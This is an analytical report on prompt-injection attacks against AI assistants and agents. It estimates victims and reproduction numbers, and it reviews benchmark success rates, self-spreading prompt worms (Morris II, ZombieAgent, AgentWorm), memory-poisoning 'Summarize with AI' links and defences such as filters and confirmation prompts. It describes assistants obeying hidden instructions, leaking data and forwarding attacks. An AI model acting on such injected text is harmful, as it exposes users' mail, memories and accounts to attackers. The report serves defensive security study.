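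Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a good objection for a company's private agent, but it is less convincing for a public chatbot, because an attacker can open an account, connect a mailbox and test the link. The provider could still notice the tests, especially if it compares activity across accounts.

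Luck seems to affect whether an attack succeeds less than one might expect from software that produces its answers partly at random. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times each on one agent. In 27 of 30 categories, the number of successes varied by at most one between runs. With only about two cases per category, that isn't a demanding test, but in 16 categories the number didn't change at all. Random variation still makes tests less informative, because one success may be luck.

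### Estimating the number of victims

A simple formula combines these conditions:

**expected victims = recipients × share who open the link × share with the needed access × success rate**

Suppose an attacker sends a link to 1,000,000 people and 2% of them open it. That makes 20,000 people. If half of these have the access that the attack needs, 10,000 are exposed. With a success rate of 1%, the attack has 100 victims:

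1,000,000 × 2% × 50% × 1% = 100

In this hypothetical example, the attacker gets data from 100 people, although each recipient's risk is only 1 in 10,000. A company with 500 employees on the list has about a 95% chance of having no victims, so it would probably see nothing worth investigating.

Each percentage applies only to the people left after the previous step. The 50%, for example, is a percentage of those who opened the link, who may not be typical of everyone who received it. The formula also assumes that the flaw stays open. If the provider fixes it when a quarter of the 20,000 have clicked, the expected number of victims falls to 25. The formula leaves out people who receive the link from a victim's assistant, whose number depends on the attack's reproduction number.

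The last term, the success rate, is the hardest to estimate, partly because it can mean two very different things.

### Two meanings of a 1% success rate

Researchers usually calculate an attack success rate by trying many texts and dividing the successes by the attempts. A result of 1% could mean that every text works on 1% of sessions, in which case a shared link would affect about 100 of the 10,000 exposed users. It could also mean that 1% of the texts work on nearly every session and the rest never work, so a link containing one of the working texts would affect nearly all 10,000.

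| | Every text works on 1% of sessions | 1% of texts work on nearly every session |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends an untested text | About 100 victims | Usually none, but almost 10,000 about once in 100 campaigns |
| Attacker tests texts first | About 100 victims | Almost 10,000 victims |

If all the texts are equally unreliable, testing doesn't help the attacker, because no text is better than the others. If a few texts are very reliable, the attacker only needs to find one of them. That would take about 100 tests on average, and about 300 tests would give a 95% chance of finding one. The attacker can do all the testing before the first victim sees the link.

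Rerunning a text that has worked once can tell these possibilities apart. Let *p* be the chance that a particular text works in a session. Among texts that have succeeded once, the chance of a second success is the average of *p*² across all texts divided by the average of *p*. That chance is 1% if *p* is 1% for every text, but close to 100% if *p* is close to 100% for one text in a hundred and zero for the others.

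### Running successful texts again

In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and at least 50% worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Across 37 scenarios, leaving out four early ones, the share of all attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This is far above the roughly 1% expected if all texts were equally unreliable. It is much closer to the second meaning, in which a few texts work very often, although 50% is well short of "nearly every session". If a tested text worked on half of the 10,000 exposed users, it would claim 5,000 victims instead of 100.

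That figure is probably too high for a malicious page. The reruns used the same scenario and conversation, so they show that an effective text still works despite random variation, but not that it works on different users. Participants in the competition could also read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which the author of a shared link can't do.

The overall rates are low partly because of how the researchers counted attempts. Participants could try a text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and every try counted. The attempts behind the 0.5% therefore include many rough drafts that no attacker would send to a million people, and possibly some texts that worked but were never submitted.

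The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on which texts are used. In the competition, it was 0.5% over all attempts and 2.5% for the 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model. In another Gray Swan test, which used only very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

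Few studies run each text often enough to measure its individual success rate. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) has a suitable design, with 24 combinations of task, model and wording, each run 50 times from a fresh start. An experiment on shared links would also need to vary the user's request, the stored memories and the connected services between runs.

### One attempt and many attempts

Developers often report the chance of success within some number of attempts. Each victim of a shared link usually gives the attacker only one attempt, so for an untested link, the one-attempt rate is closer to the last term of the formula. The repeated-attempt rate is more relevant to the testing stage, where it approximates the attacker's chance of finding an attack that works.

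Anthropic reports the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt and within 15 attempts, using a benchmark it built with Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other developers. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked well across different models. For Claude Opus 5, the chance of success was 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic, with a 16.5% chance of success within 15 attempts.

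Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models came out best, so the results deserve some caution. It tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, and that would favour its competitors. However, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had targeted their own models in its earlier competition. A newer model may have learned to resist that style of attack without resisting unfamiliar ones equally well.

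OpenAI and Google publish less about this. In June 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the developers' disclosures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had one section on the subject, which gave a score for resisting known attacks on connectors. Google gave no injection figures. A score against known attacks doesn't reliably predict what happens when an attacker keeps rewriting the text, so the best public figures for OpenAI's newer model come from a competitor.

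#### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic also tested its models against attackers that adapt to their target. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 with thinking on. The percentages are averages over all attempts in all scenarios. The fifth column shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

| Setting | Scenarios × attempts in each | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if evenly spread | Successful attempts with safeguards |
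|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 27 | 0.18% |
| Using a computer's screen | 14 × 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 9 | 0.25% |
| Using a browser | 129 × 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 40 | 0% |

In the browser test, attacks succeeded in only 11 scenarios, where they worked more than 40% of the time on average. In the computer-screen test, all of the roughly 15 successes were in a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked.

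Older models show the same pattern over longer runs. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but The Decoder reports an actual figure of 63%. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If those attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would have been almost certain to succeed.

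Some situations therefore resist attack repeatedly, while others are easily exploited. This differs slightly from the second meaning of a 1% rate, because an adaptive attacker may use a different text each time, so the evidence shows which situations are vulnerable rather than which texts are reliable. For a shared link, the vulnerability of the situation and the reliability of the text are connected, because the link's author chooses the page and can guess what most readers will ask about it. If that situation is vulnerable, many of the people who open the link will be in it.

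#### How far to trust the low rates

The attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the newest ones. The 0.56% figure therefore better shows how well an old attack works after an update than what someone could achieve by practising on Opus 5. The attacker in the screen test practised directly on the test cases.

Both tests used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes using Shade on 85 recorded agent tasks. It warns that comparisons between developers are unreliable because Shade was trained against Claude models. An attacker trained this way may miss weaknesses in other models.

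The browser result with safeguards is the most encouraging. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which checks incoming text for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. But the sample was small, at 129 scenarios. Even if they were typical of real use, zero successes would be consistent with weaknesses in up to about 2% of situations. Some users run the product with only the check on incoming text, and Anthropic did not report a browser rate for that configuration.

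Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported for it, but Anthropic also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow at least some malicious instructions.

These rates don't apply to pre-filled links. The tests put the attacker's text in a web page, file or other material the model reads, where developers train models to distrust instructions. A pre-filled link's text arrives as the user's own message. For RovoBlast, Varonis says only that one click was "usually" enough. If that meant 80%, 8,000 of the 10,000 exposed users in the example would be victims, and the attacker would need almost no testing.

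## How malicious links spread between people and between assistants

The estimate of 100 victims assumed that the attacker had already sent the link to a million people. A malicious link can spread in three ways:

- **Broadcast.** One party sends the link to many people, for example by email, in an advertisement, behind a button on a website or as a QR code.
- **Imitation.** Other people copy the method and make links of their own.
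- **Self-propagation.** An assistant that has followed the attacker's instructions passes the link or the text on, and the next person's assistant may do the same.

Broadcast ends when the sender stops sending the link, and imitation continues only if new people choose to copy the method. Self-propagation could keep growing without further work from anyone, but the evidence for it comes from researchers' tests.

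### Broadcast

Sending a link to a million people is not difficult. On May 5, 2026, Microsoft detected 4,500 phishing emails, almost all sent to South Africa, that used "ChatGPT" as the sender's name and asked recipients to update their payment details. They were part of a campaign that sent as many as 100,000 emails in one day to South Africa, Switzerland and Austria. At that rate, an attacker could email a million people in ten days.

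That campaign was ordinary phishing. The links led to pages that collected card numbers, and no assistant was involved. But the same emails could have contained a pre-filled link, which might have got past mail filters more easily because it leads to an assistant's real website.

An attacker can use advertisements to reach people without having their addresses. Oasis Security suggested this as a way to deliver its Claudy Day attack on Claude.

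### When an assistant repeats the link

An assistant can make a malicious link posted to many people more effective by repeating it in an answer. Criminals used Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, this way in 2025.

X does not allow links in promoted posts, which advertisers pay to show to more people. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) describes how fraudsters got around the ban. They promoted videos with adult content as bait and put a link in the small "From:" field under each video, a field that X apparently did not scan. Then they replied to their own posts, tagged Grok and asked where the video came from. Grok answered publicly with the link.

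Nati Tal, head of research at the security firm Guardio Labs, described the trick on X on September 3, 2025, and reported it to the company, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days. Each had published hundreds or even thousands of similar posts, typically until X suspended the account. The links led through advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA tests and software that steals information.

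Tal argues that Grok's reply gave the link undeserved credibility. X treats Grok's account as trustworthy, and a link that Grok has repeated may also rank higher in search engines, though The Hacker News reports no measurement of that effect. Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links* gives Tal's figure of 100,000 to more than 5 million impressions (times X displayed a post) for the promoted posts. Some viewers would not have scrolled down to Grok's reply, and only some of those who did would have clicked the link, so the number of victims is unknown.

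The Grok case was not a shared-link attack. Grok correctly answered a user's question, and the victims were the people who clicked. The attack did not use their assistants or their logins. The case is still relevant because Grok answers in public. Everyone who reads a thread on X can see Grok's reply, whereas a fake alert in a ChatGPT summary appears only to the person who asked for the summary.

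A private assistant can also make a malicious request more credible to its user. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, reports on emails described by the security firm Barracuda that targeted both recipients and their assistants. One had a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the message. Another told the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. An employee who had ignored the email might then have found the same request in a to-do list from a tool they trusted.

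Arntz notes that the hidden text reaches the model only if the mail program passes it on, which varies between products. He gives no figures for how often these emails worked.

### Imitation: the "Summarize with AI" buttons

The best evidence of imitation comes from companies trying to promote themselves. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, published in February 2026, describes a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic. The review found about 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law, software and recipes.

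The companies, one of which was a security vendor, had mostly put their links behind buttons on their websites, although some links arrived by email. A visitor who clicked the button expected a summary of the page. The link opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt containing that request and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole advertisements for the assistant to remember, including lists of product features.

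These links meet all three conditions of a shared-link attack. Every visitor gets the same link, the company doesn't need to know anything about the visitor, and their session gives access to the assistant's memory. Microsoft found that real businesses, not hackers or scammers, were behind every case.

The similar wording suggests that the 31 companies copied the idea rather than each inventing it. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools. One, CiteMET, is a free package of code for adding such buttons to a website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names another, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links with one click. Their makers market them as a way to get AI systems to cite a website more often, much as other companies market tools for raising a site's search ranking. Some companies may have installed a plugin without thinking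 of it as an attack.

The Decoder also describes a real website with buttons for six assistants: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI. A company with these buttons doesn't need to know which assistant a visitor uses.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how many memories changed or how many later recommendations were different. In a demonstration with a fictional website, the assistant saved the site as the user's preferred source. But Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

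Microsoft calls the practice a growing trend, but a single count over 60 days cannot show growth. The count probably understates how many companies do this, because it would have missed any button whose link never appeared in an email.

As more companies copy the technique, blocking links becomes a less effective way to control it. If a mail filter blocks one company's link, the other 30 companies' links still work, and anyone with the plugin can make another. Changing how an assistant handles pre-filled prompts would affect all of these links.

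### The reproduction number

An attack that spreads by itself behaves like an infectious disease, and the same number determines whether it grows. The *reproduction number* is the average number of new victims that each victim's assistant produces:

**reproduction number = onward messages × share read by another assistant × success rate**

Suppose that each affected assistant sends the attack to 50 people, and that 10% of those messages reach another assistant that reads them. If the attack succeeds on 10% of the assistants that read it, the reproduction number is 0.5:

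50 × 10% × 10% = 0.5

Each group of victims is half the size of the one before, so the attack dies out. If the success rate is 30%, the attack grows:

50 × 10% × 30% = 1.5

If a broadcast produces 100 victims and the reproduction number is 0.5, the next round adds 50 victims, the one after adds 25, and so on, for a total of about 200. If the reproduction number is 1.5, the tenth round alone adds almost 5,800 victims and brings the total to more than 17,000, as long as nobody fixes the flaw and there are enough people left to affect.

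An attack can also do extra damage with a reproduction number below 1. At 0.9, the original 100 victims would eventually become about 1,000. But with the 1% success rate from the earlier example, each assistant would have to send 1,000 messages to reach 1, and somebody would probably notice.

These calculations use averages, which can mislead when some people have far more contacts than others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how Kephart and White modelled computer viruses as epidemics and found that an infection persists only above a threshold, which depends on how often computers are in contact and how quickly people clean them. In *scale-free networks*, where a few members have enormous numbers of connections, that threshold falls towards zero. Mailboxes that send an average of 50 onward messages might include one with 10,000 contacts, so a reproduction number slightly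 below 1 does not guarantee that an attack will die out.

### Morris II: a worm made of text

A *worm* is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, often without anyone opening a file. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had a mock assistant forward a poisoned email. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a more complete version in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) and called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

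The researchers did not attack an existing product. They wrote their own email assistant, ran it on virtual machines on their laptops and gave it 50 real emails from one researcher's account. The assistant stored each email in a database. Before it drafted a reply, it searched the database for related emails and gave them to the model as background. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an email containing a *self-replicating prompt*, which makes a model copy the prompt itself into its answer. The recipient's assistant stored the email.
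2. Another person wrote to the recipient. While preparing a reply, the assistant found the attacker's email in its database and passed it to the model.
3. The model wrote a reply that contained a copy of the prompt, along with email addresses and phone numbers from the recipient's other messages.
4. The other person's assistant stored that reply and could pass the attack on in the same way.

The results depended on how many stored emails the assistant retrieved for each reply. The table shows the figures for Google's Gemini Pro.

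| Emails retrieved | Chance that the poisoned email was among them | Model copied the prompt and leaked data | Attack passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 emails |

An assistant that retrieved few emails usually missed the poisoned one. An assistant that retrieved many nearly always found it, but Gemini copied the prompt less reliably with more text to read, so the attack spread best when the assistant retrieved a moderate number. GPT-4 passed the attack on once in every two to five emails when the assistant retrieved 15 or more.

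The researchers also tested a version that did not have to wait for another email. An image attached to a message made the assistant forward the message to new people immediately after processing it.

Fifty emails from one academic's account are a small sample. For a later version, the researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In one configuration, about one in five of the messages the assistant generated compromised a new assistant. If such an assistant sent 50 replies and every recipient used the same sort of assistant, it would compromise about ten others. If only 10% of recipients did, the reproduction number would be about 1 (50 × 10% × 20%), the threshold between dying out and growing.

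People often call Morris II a "zero-click" attack because the recipient does not have to open a link or an attachment. The assistant still has to store the email, retrieve it later and use it in a reply, so an assistant that cannot do all three would not spread it.

In January 2025, Cohen and colleagues added a filter called the Virtual Donkey. It caught every copy of the worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. *Here Comes the AI Worm* renames the attack RAGworm and also applies it to spreading propaganda and promoting content.

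### ZombieAgent: the attacker's server sends the messages

Radware's ZombieAgent used the real ChatGPT, connected to a Gmail account. To spread the attack, the researchers sent an email with hidden instructions. The next time the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email, collected addresses from the inbox and sent them to the researchers' server. The server was then meant to email the same instructions to each address. SecurityWeek also describes the attacker, not ChatGPT, as the sender of the new messages.

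ZombieAgent is therefore only partly self-propagating, because the assistant finds the next victims but a conventional program contacts them. This helps the attacker, since the attack doesn't depend on ChatGPT sending emails without asking the user. But the attack stops spreading if someone shuts down the server, and the new emails would probably not come from the victim's own account, so recipients would have less reason to trust them.

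The middle term of the reproduction number could also be small. An email from the server has no effect unless the recipient has connected a mail account to ChatGPT and asks ChatGPT to do something in that account while the email is still in the inbox.

Radware (2026) warned in a press release that the flaw "could fuel" a worm-like campaign inside organisations, but this is a forecast. Bugcrowd reproduced the flaw, and Radware claims that an improved version of its attack succeeded 100% of the time. However, Radware's technical write-up does not report how many attempts this involved or how many accounts the attack spread through in sequence.

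### Agents that pass a link to each other

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a self-propagating link. The experiment used OpenClaw, free software for running an AI agent on one's own computer, which has more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, open web pages, post in group chats and edit the text files that hold its standing instructions.

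In one version of the attack, an infected agent posts a link in a group chat. Another agent opens the page and copies the instructions there into its own files. It then posts the link when it talks to others, so the address stays the same however many agents pass it on.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, with unmodified OpenClaw software and five models. A trial counted as a success only if the target agent saved the instructions, carried out a harmful task after a restart and passed the attack on. In each trial, the infected agent could make up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each. The researchers also let the attack pass from agent to agent for up to five hops, apparently using MiniMax-M2.5, the model on which it worked best.

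| What the infected agent passed on | Success across the five models | Average number of hops |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| A recommendation to install a malicious add-on | 82% | 4.8 |
| The instructions themselves, written out again | 55% | 3.0 |

A link was slightly less likely to succeed than rewritten text, but it spread further because every agent that opened it received the original instructions. When agents rewrote the instructions instead, each rewrite weakened them, so an order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a colleague.

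Some agents passed the attack on without carrying out the harmful task, so someone looking only for damage would miss them. Kimi K2.5, the most resistant model, carried out the task in 48% of trials but passed the attack on in 55%.

#### From the experiment to 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues calculated reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2 by multiplying five contacts by each model's overall success rate. They left out the middle term of the formula because they assumed that every contact is a vulnerable agent that reads the message. If only one contact in ten were, the highest figure would fall from 4.2 to 0.42.

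These figures cover a single round of interaction, and an infected agent keeps posting until somebody cleans it, so the attack would not necessarily die out. In the researchers' model, operators clean 5% of infected agents per round, so an agent stays infected for 20 rounds on average. Even at 0.42 new infections per round, it could infect about eight others in that time if it kept meeting new ones. An attack that survives in an agent's files therefore has many more chances to spread than one that ends with the session.

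If all contacts are vulnerable, the model predicts that 95% to 97% of 40,000 agents would eventually be infected at any given time. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in each round, the figure would be 37% to 58%. Both projections are calculated from an equation. The researchers expect the attack to spread more slowly in reality because busy chats would bury the message, people might notice it, and some owners change the default settings.

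#### Other agents

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that, in controlled tests, made three hops between three open-source agent programs with no human action after the start. The attack relied on the task lists that such agents check at regular intervals. An agent wrote the attacker's text into its list, read it again at the next check and posted it where other agents would see it.

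To keep the text effective after agents summarised or paraphrased it, Zha and Wang used one model to rewrite it, a second to imitate those changes, and a third to judge whether the result would still work. They have withheld the programs' names while the developers prepare fixes. They describe how often agents complied only as "high" or "lower", which is too imprecise for calculating a reproduction number.

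Attacks can also spread through coding assistants. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 attacks that use prompts as malware, includes a demonstration called AgentHopper. It spread through repositories, where programmers store and share a project's code.

"AI worm" can also mean a program that uses a language model to break into one computer after another over a network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes such a program, which works even if the victim has no assistant.

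### Spread outside tests

The researchers who ran these experiments report no self-propagating link attacks on consumer assistants outside tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one that anyone has seen spreading on public email systems.

An infection would also have more difficulty spreading between consumer assistants than between OpenClaw agents. A chat assistant usually reads mail only when its user asks, so each step could take hours or days, and some products require the user's approval before sending anything. A central fix by the provider would protect all its users, whereas each OpenClaw owner would have to fix their own agent.

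Scheduled agents weaken the first two of these obstacles. Zenity's agent messaged the victim's colleagues on Teams without the user's involvement, but its phishing link targeted the colleagues, not their assistants. If the agent had sent the original ChatGPT link instead, any colleague who clicked it and met the attack's other requirements could have ended up with a malicious agent too. The reproduction number would then have depended mainly on how many colleagues trusted a link from someone they knew.

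## What can be defended user by user, and what only the provider can do

Users and their employers can check links, refuse requests, delete memories and disconnect services without waiting for a provider to fix a flaw. These are per-user defences, because each one deals with a single account or session. Some filters run by providers are also per-user defences, since they check each session separately. A provider-side defence applies to everyone at once and can use information that no single account contains.

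### Checking the link

Users can stop an attack earliest by not opening the link. Microsoft advises people to hover over links to see where they lead, be suspicious of "Summarize with AI" buttons, and treat links to assistants as carefully as downloaded programs.

Checking a link's address before clicking takes a few seconds, and cautious people will skip some useful links. It works best against crude prompts like those behind the buttons, because anyone who decodes the address can read the instruction to remember a company. It would have helped much less against RovoBlast, whose link led to Atlassian's real site, and it couldn't have revealed Reprompt's later instructions, which weren't in the link. Varonis tells Copilot users to read a pre-filled prompt before it runs, but the CoSnitch prompt ran as soon as the page loaded, so its victims would have had no time to read it.

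When the malicious instructions are on a web page, the address looks like any other. Opening the page may not reveal them either, because the site can use cloaking to show the AI assistant different content from what it shows a person.

### Confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt comes much later in the attack, when the assistant has already followed the attacker's text and is about to send an email or run a command. In principle, the user can stop any action that the product asks about, however the attacker tricked the assistant. But the prompts constantly interrupt users, and people get used to approving them.

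The largest test is in Anthropic's company post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this figure doesn't show whether users read the prompts. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

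The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published these figures while promoting a replacement for the prompts. But the testers had equally little at stake early and late in a session, so low stakes don't explain the drop from 17% to 5%, which was probably due to habit.

One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) clicks through repeated permission prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes bypasses permissions from the start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the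 script do anything.

People refuse more often when they understand the question. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the tool presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested plain-language prompts on 113 people outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and asked the user about the others. The rest set their own rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

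| Who decided | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | Out-of-scope actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Setting rules in advance was meant to spare people from making decisions in the middle of a task, but an "ask" rule still requires them. A "never" rule would have blocked those actions, however reasonable they looked at the time.

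The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. Nothing real was at stake, and the extra actions came from the simulated assistant, not an attacker, so these figures don't measure how often a malicious link would succeed. They do suggest that people approve requests that look helpful, and an attacker can make a request look helpful. In the group that decided every time, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, though nobody had asked it to.

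#### Trust prompts

Some products ask one broad question at the start, such as whether the user trusts a project folder, instead of many small ones. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports attacks that the firm Forever Security found in five AI coding assistants. In three of them, opening a single file from a malicious project could expose the rest of the developer's disk, including passwords and keys. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing the prompt that asks developers whether they trust the folder.

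Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, says a project is unusable in these tools unless the developer trusts it, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He thinks the prompt provides no protection. This is his impression, not a measured rate, and a developer who refuses is presumably safer. But his explanation is convincing, because if the only way to refuse is to stop using the tool, most people will agree, and the company can then say that the user accepted the risk. Anthropic's position seems to have been unsettled, since it accepted a report that another firm filed one day after Forever's.

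An approval prompt also can't protect users if the attacker turns it off. Zenity's link bypassed approval by creating an agent that could use Outlook without it.

### Reviewing memory

Users can stop an attack that relies on a planted memory by deleting the memory before a later session uses it. Microsoft recommends reviewing an assistant's stored memories, removing unfamiliar ones, and considering a complete reset after clicking a questionable link. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can also turn memory off. Doing so prevents this kind of lasting effect, but it means losing personalisation and doesn't prevent theft during the session.

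Reviewing saved memories only works if the user recognises the bad entry. An entry such as "Prefers to book with this company" looks like many genuine memories, and the user may not remember whether they said it. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. This may reveal the false memory, but that memory is still loaded when the assistant answers and could influence the explanation.

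Software could do some of the searching. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for use after an assistant has misbehaved. It estimates how much each stored memory contributed to the behaviour, looks for entries that fit poorly with the others, and ranks suspicious entries for removal. The method substantially reduced attack success in two kinds of test, but someone has to notice the misbehaviour first, and an odd recommendation is easy to miss. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) adds that poisoned memories can be so entangled with useful ones that removing them damages the assistant. Its method gradually weakens suspicious entries and reinforces those that seem sound.

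### Disconnecting services

Disconnecting a service limits what an assistant can reach if it follows an attacker's instructions, even when nobody recognises the attack. CoSnitch could read Gmail only if the victim had connected Gmail to Copilot. Varonis advises companies to check whether each connection is necessary.

Disconnecting mail from the assistant is probably the most dependable thing a user can do. If half of the connected users who would open a malicious link disconnect their mail first, the number who can lose their mail this way falls by half, however good the attacker's text is. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer answer questions about the user's mail.

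A smaller step, if the product allows it, is to connect the assistant to one project folder instead of the whole drive, which leaves an attacker much less to steal. Three of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* preferred to keep agents within a particular file, folder or working directory.

Some data stays within reach no matter what the user disconnects. The Claudy Day attack took past conversations from a Claude account with no connectors, and Rovo is built into the Atlassian products whose documents it searches. People also reconnect services when they need them, and if an attacker's instruction is still in memory, it may then have the access it lacked before.

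### Browsing while logged out

An assistant inside a browser can act on any site where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits researchers carried out attacks on several such browsers, ranging from spreading false information to leaking data between sites. Their *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) names inadequate isolation as the root cause. If the assistant works in a separate browser profile with no logins, an instruction on a web page can't make it access the user's bank account.

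Some browsers limit the assistant's access so that users don't have to do it themselves. According to the security firm Wiz's *2025 Year-End Review*, Brave's assistant runs by default in an isolated profile with its own cookies, and Opera's browser keeps its assistant away from high-risk pages such as banking sites.

Logging out of sites limits what an agent can do, because many of the tasks people want an agent for, such as changing a booking, need a login. Once the user logs in for the task, they lose the protection for that site. Logging out also doesn't disable connectors, so Copilot can still read a connected Gmail account after the user logs out of Gmail in the browser. A pre-filled link to the assistant's own site still works on anyone logged in to the assistant.

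### Filters that judge one session

A filter checks the text entering a session or the actions the assistant is about to take. Anthropic's auto mode does both. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Adding human approval would have made little difference, because the testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed.

A determined attacker gets through more often. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks written to defeat it. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

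Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode, so this test could hardly measure the filter's effect. The difference was larger for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, where GPT-5.6 Sol followed the injected instructions in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with the automated reviewer. The reviewer seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

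Filters have more trouble with text that doesn't look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) shows a 2025 attack email that reads like a colleague's note about a company restructuring. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails on a related subject. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss attacks this well developed, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

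The problem is worse for plain falsehoods. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) planted false statements in an assistant's memory and tested a content filter against them. The filter refused none of the 360 poisoned memories because they contained no instructions to detect. These memories made up 1.2% of the stored material, but accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%.

Many users share the same filter, so an attacker can test a text against it from their own account. If the text gets through, it may well get through on other users' accounts too.

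### Why protecting each user leaves a gap

Even if these defences worked well together, a small risk to each user would add up across many users, as in the earlier example of 100 victims among a million recipients. Each user's risk is also unlikely to reach zero. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to eliminate prompt injection completely, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning.

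Protecting individual users is still worthwhile despite this arithmetic. If a better filter makes each user ten times safer, there are a tenth as many victims. But even a very good filter can't compare accounts if it has access to only one.

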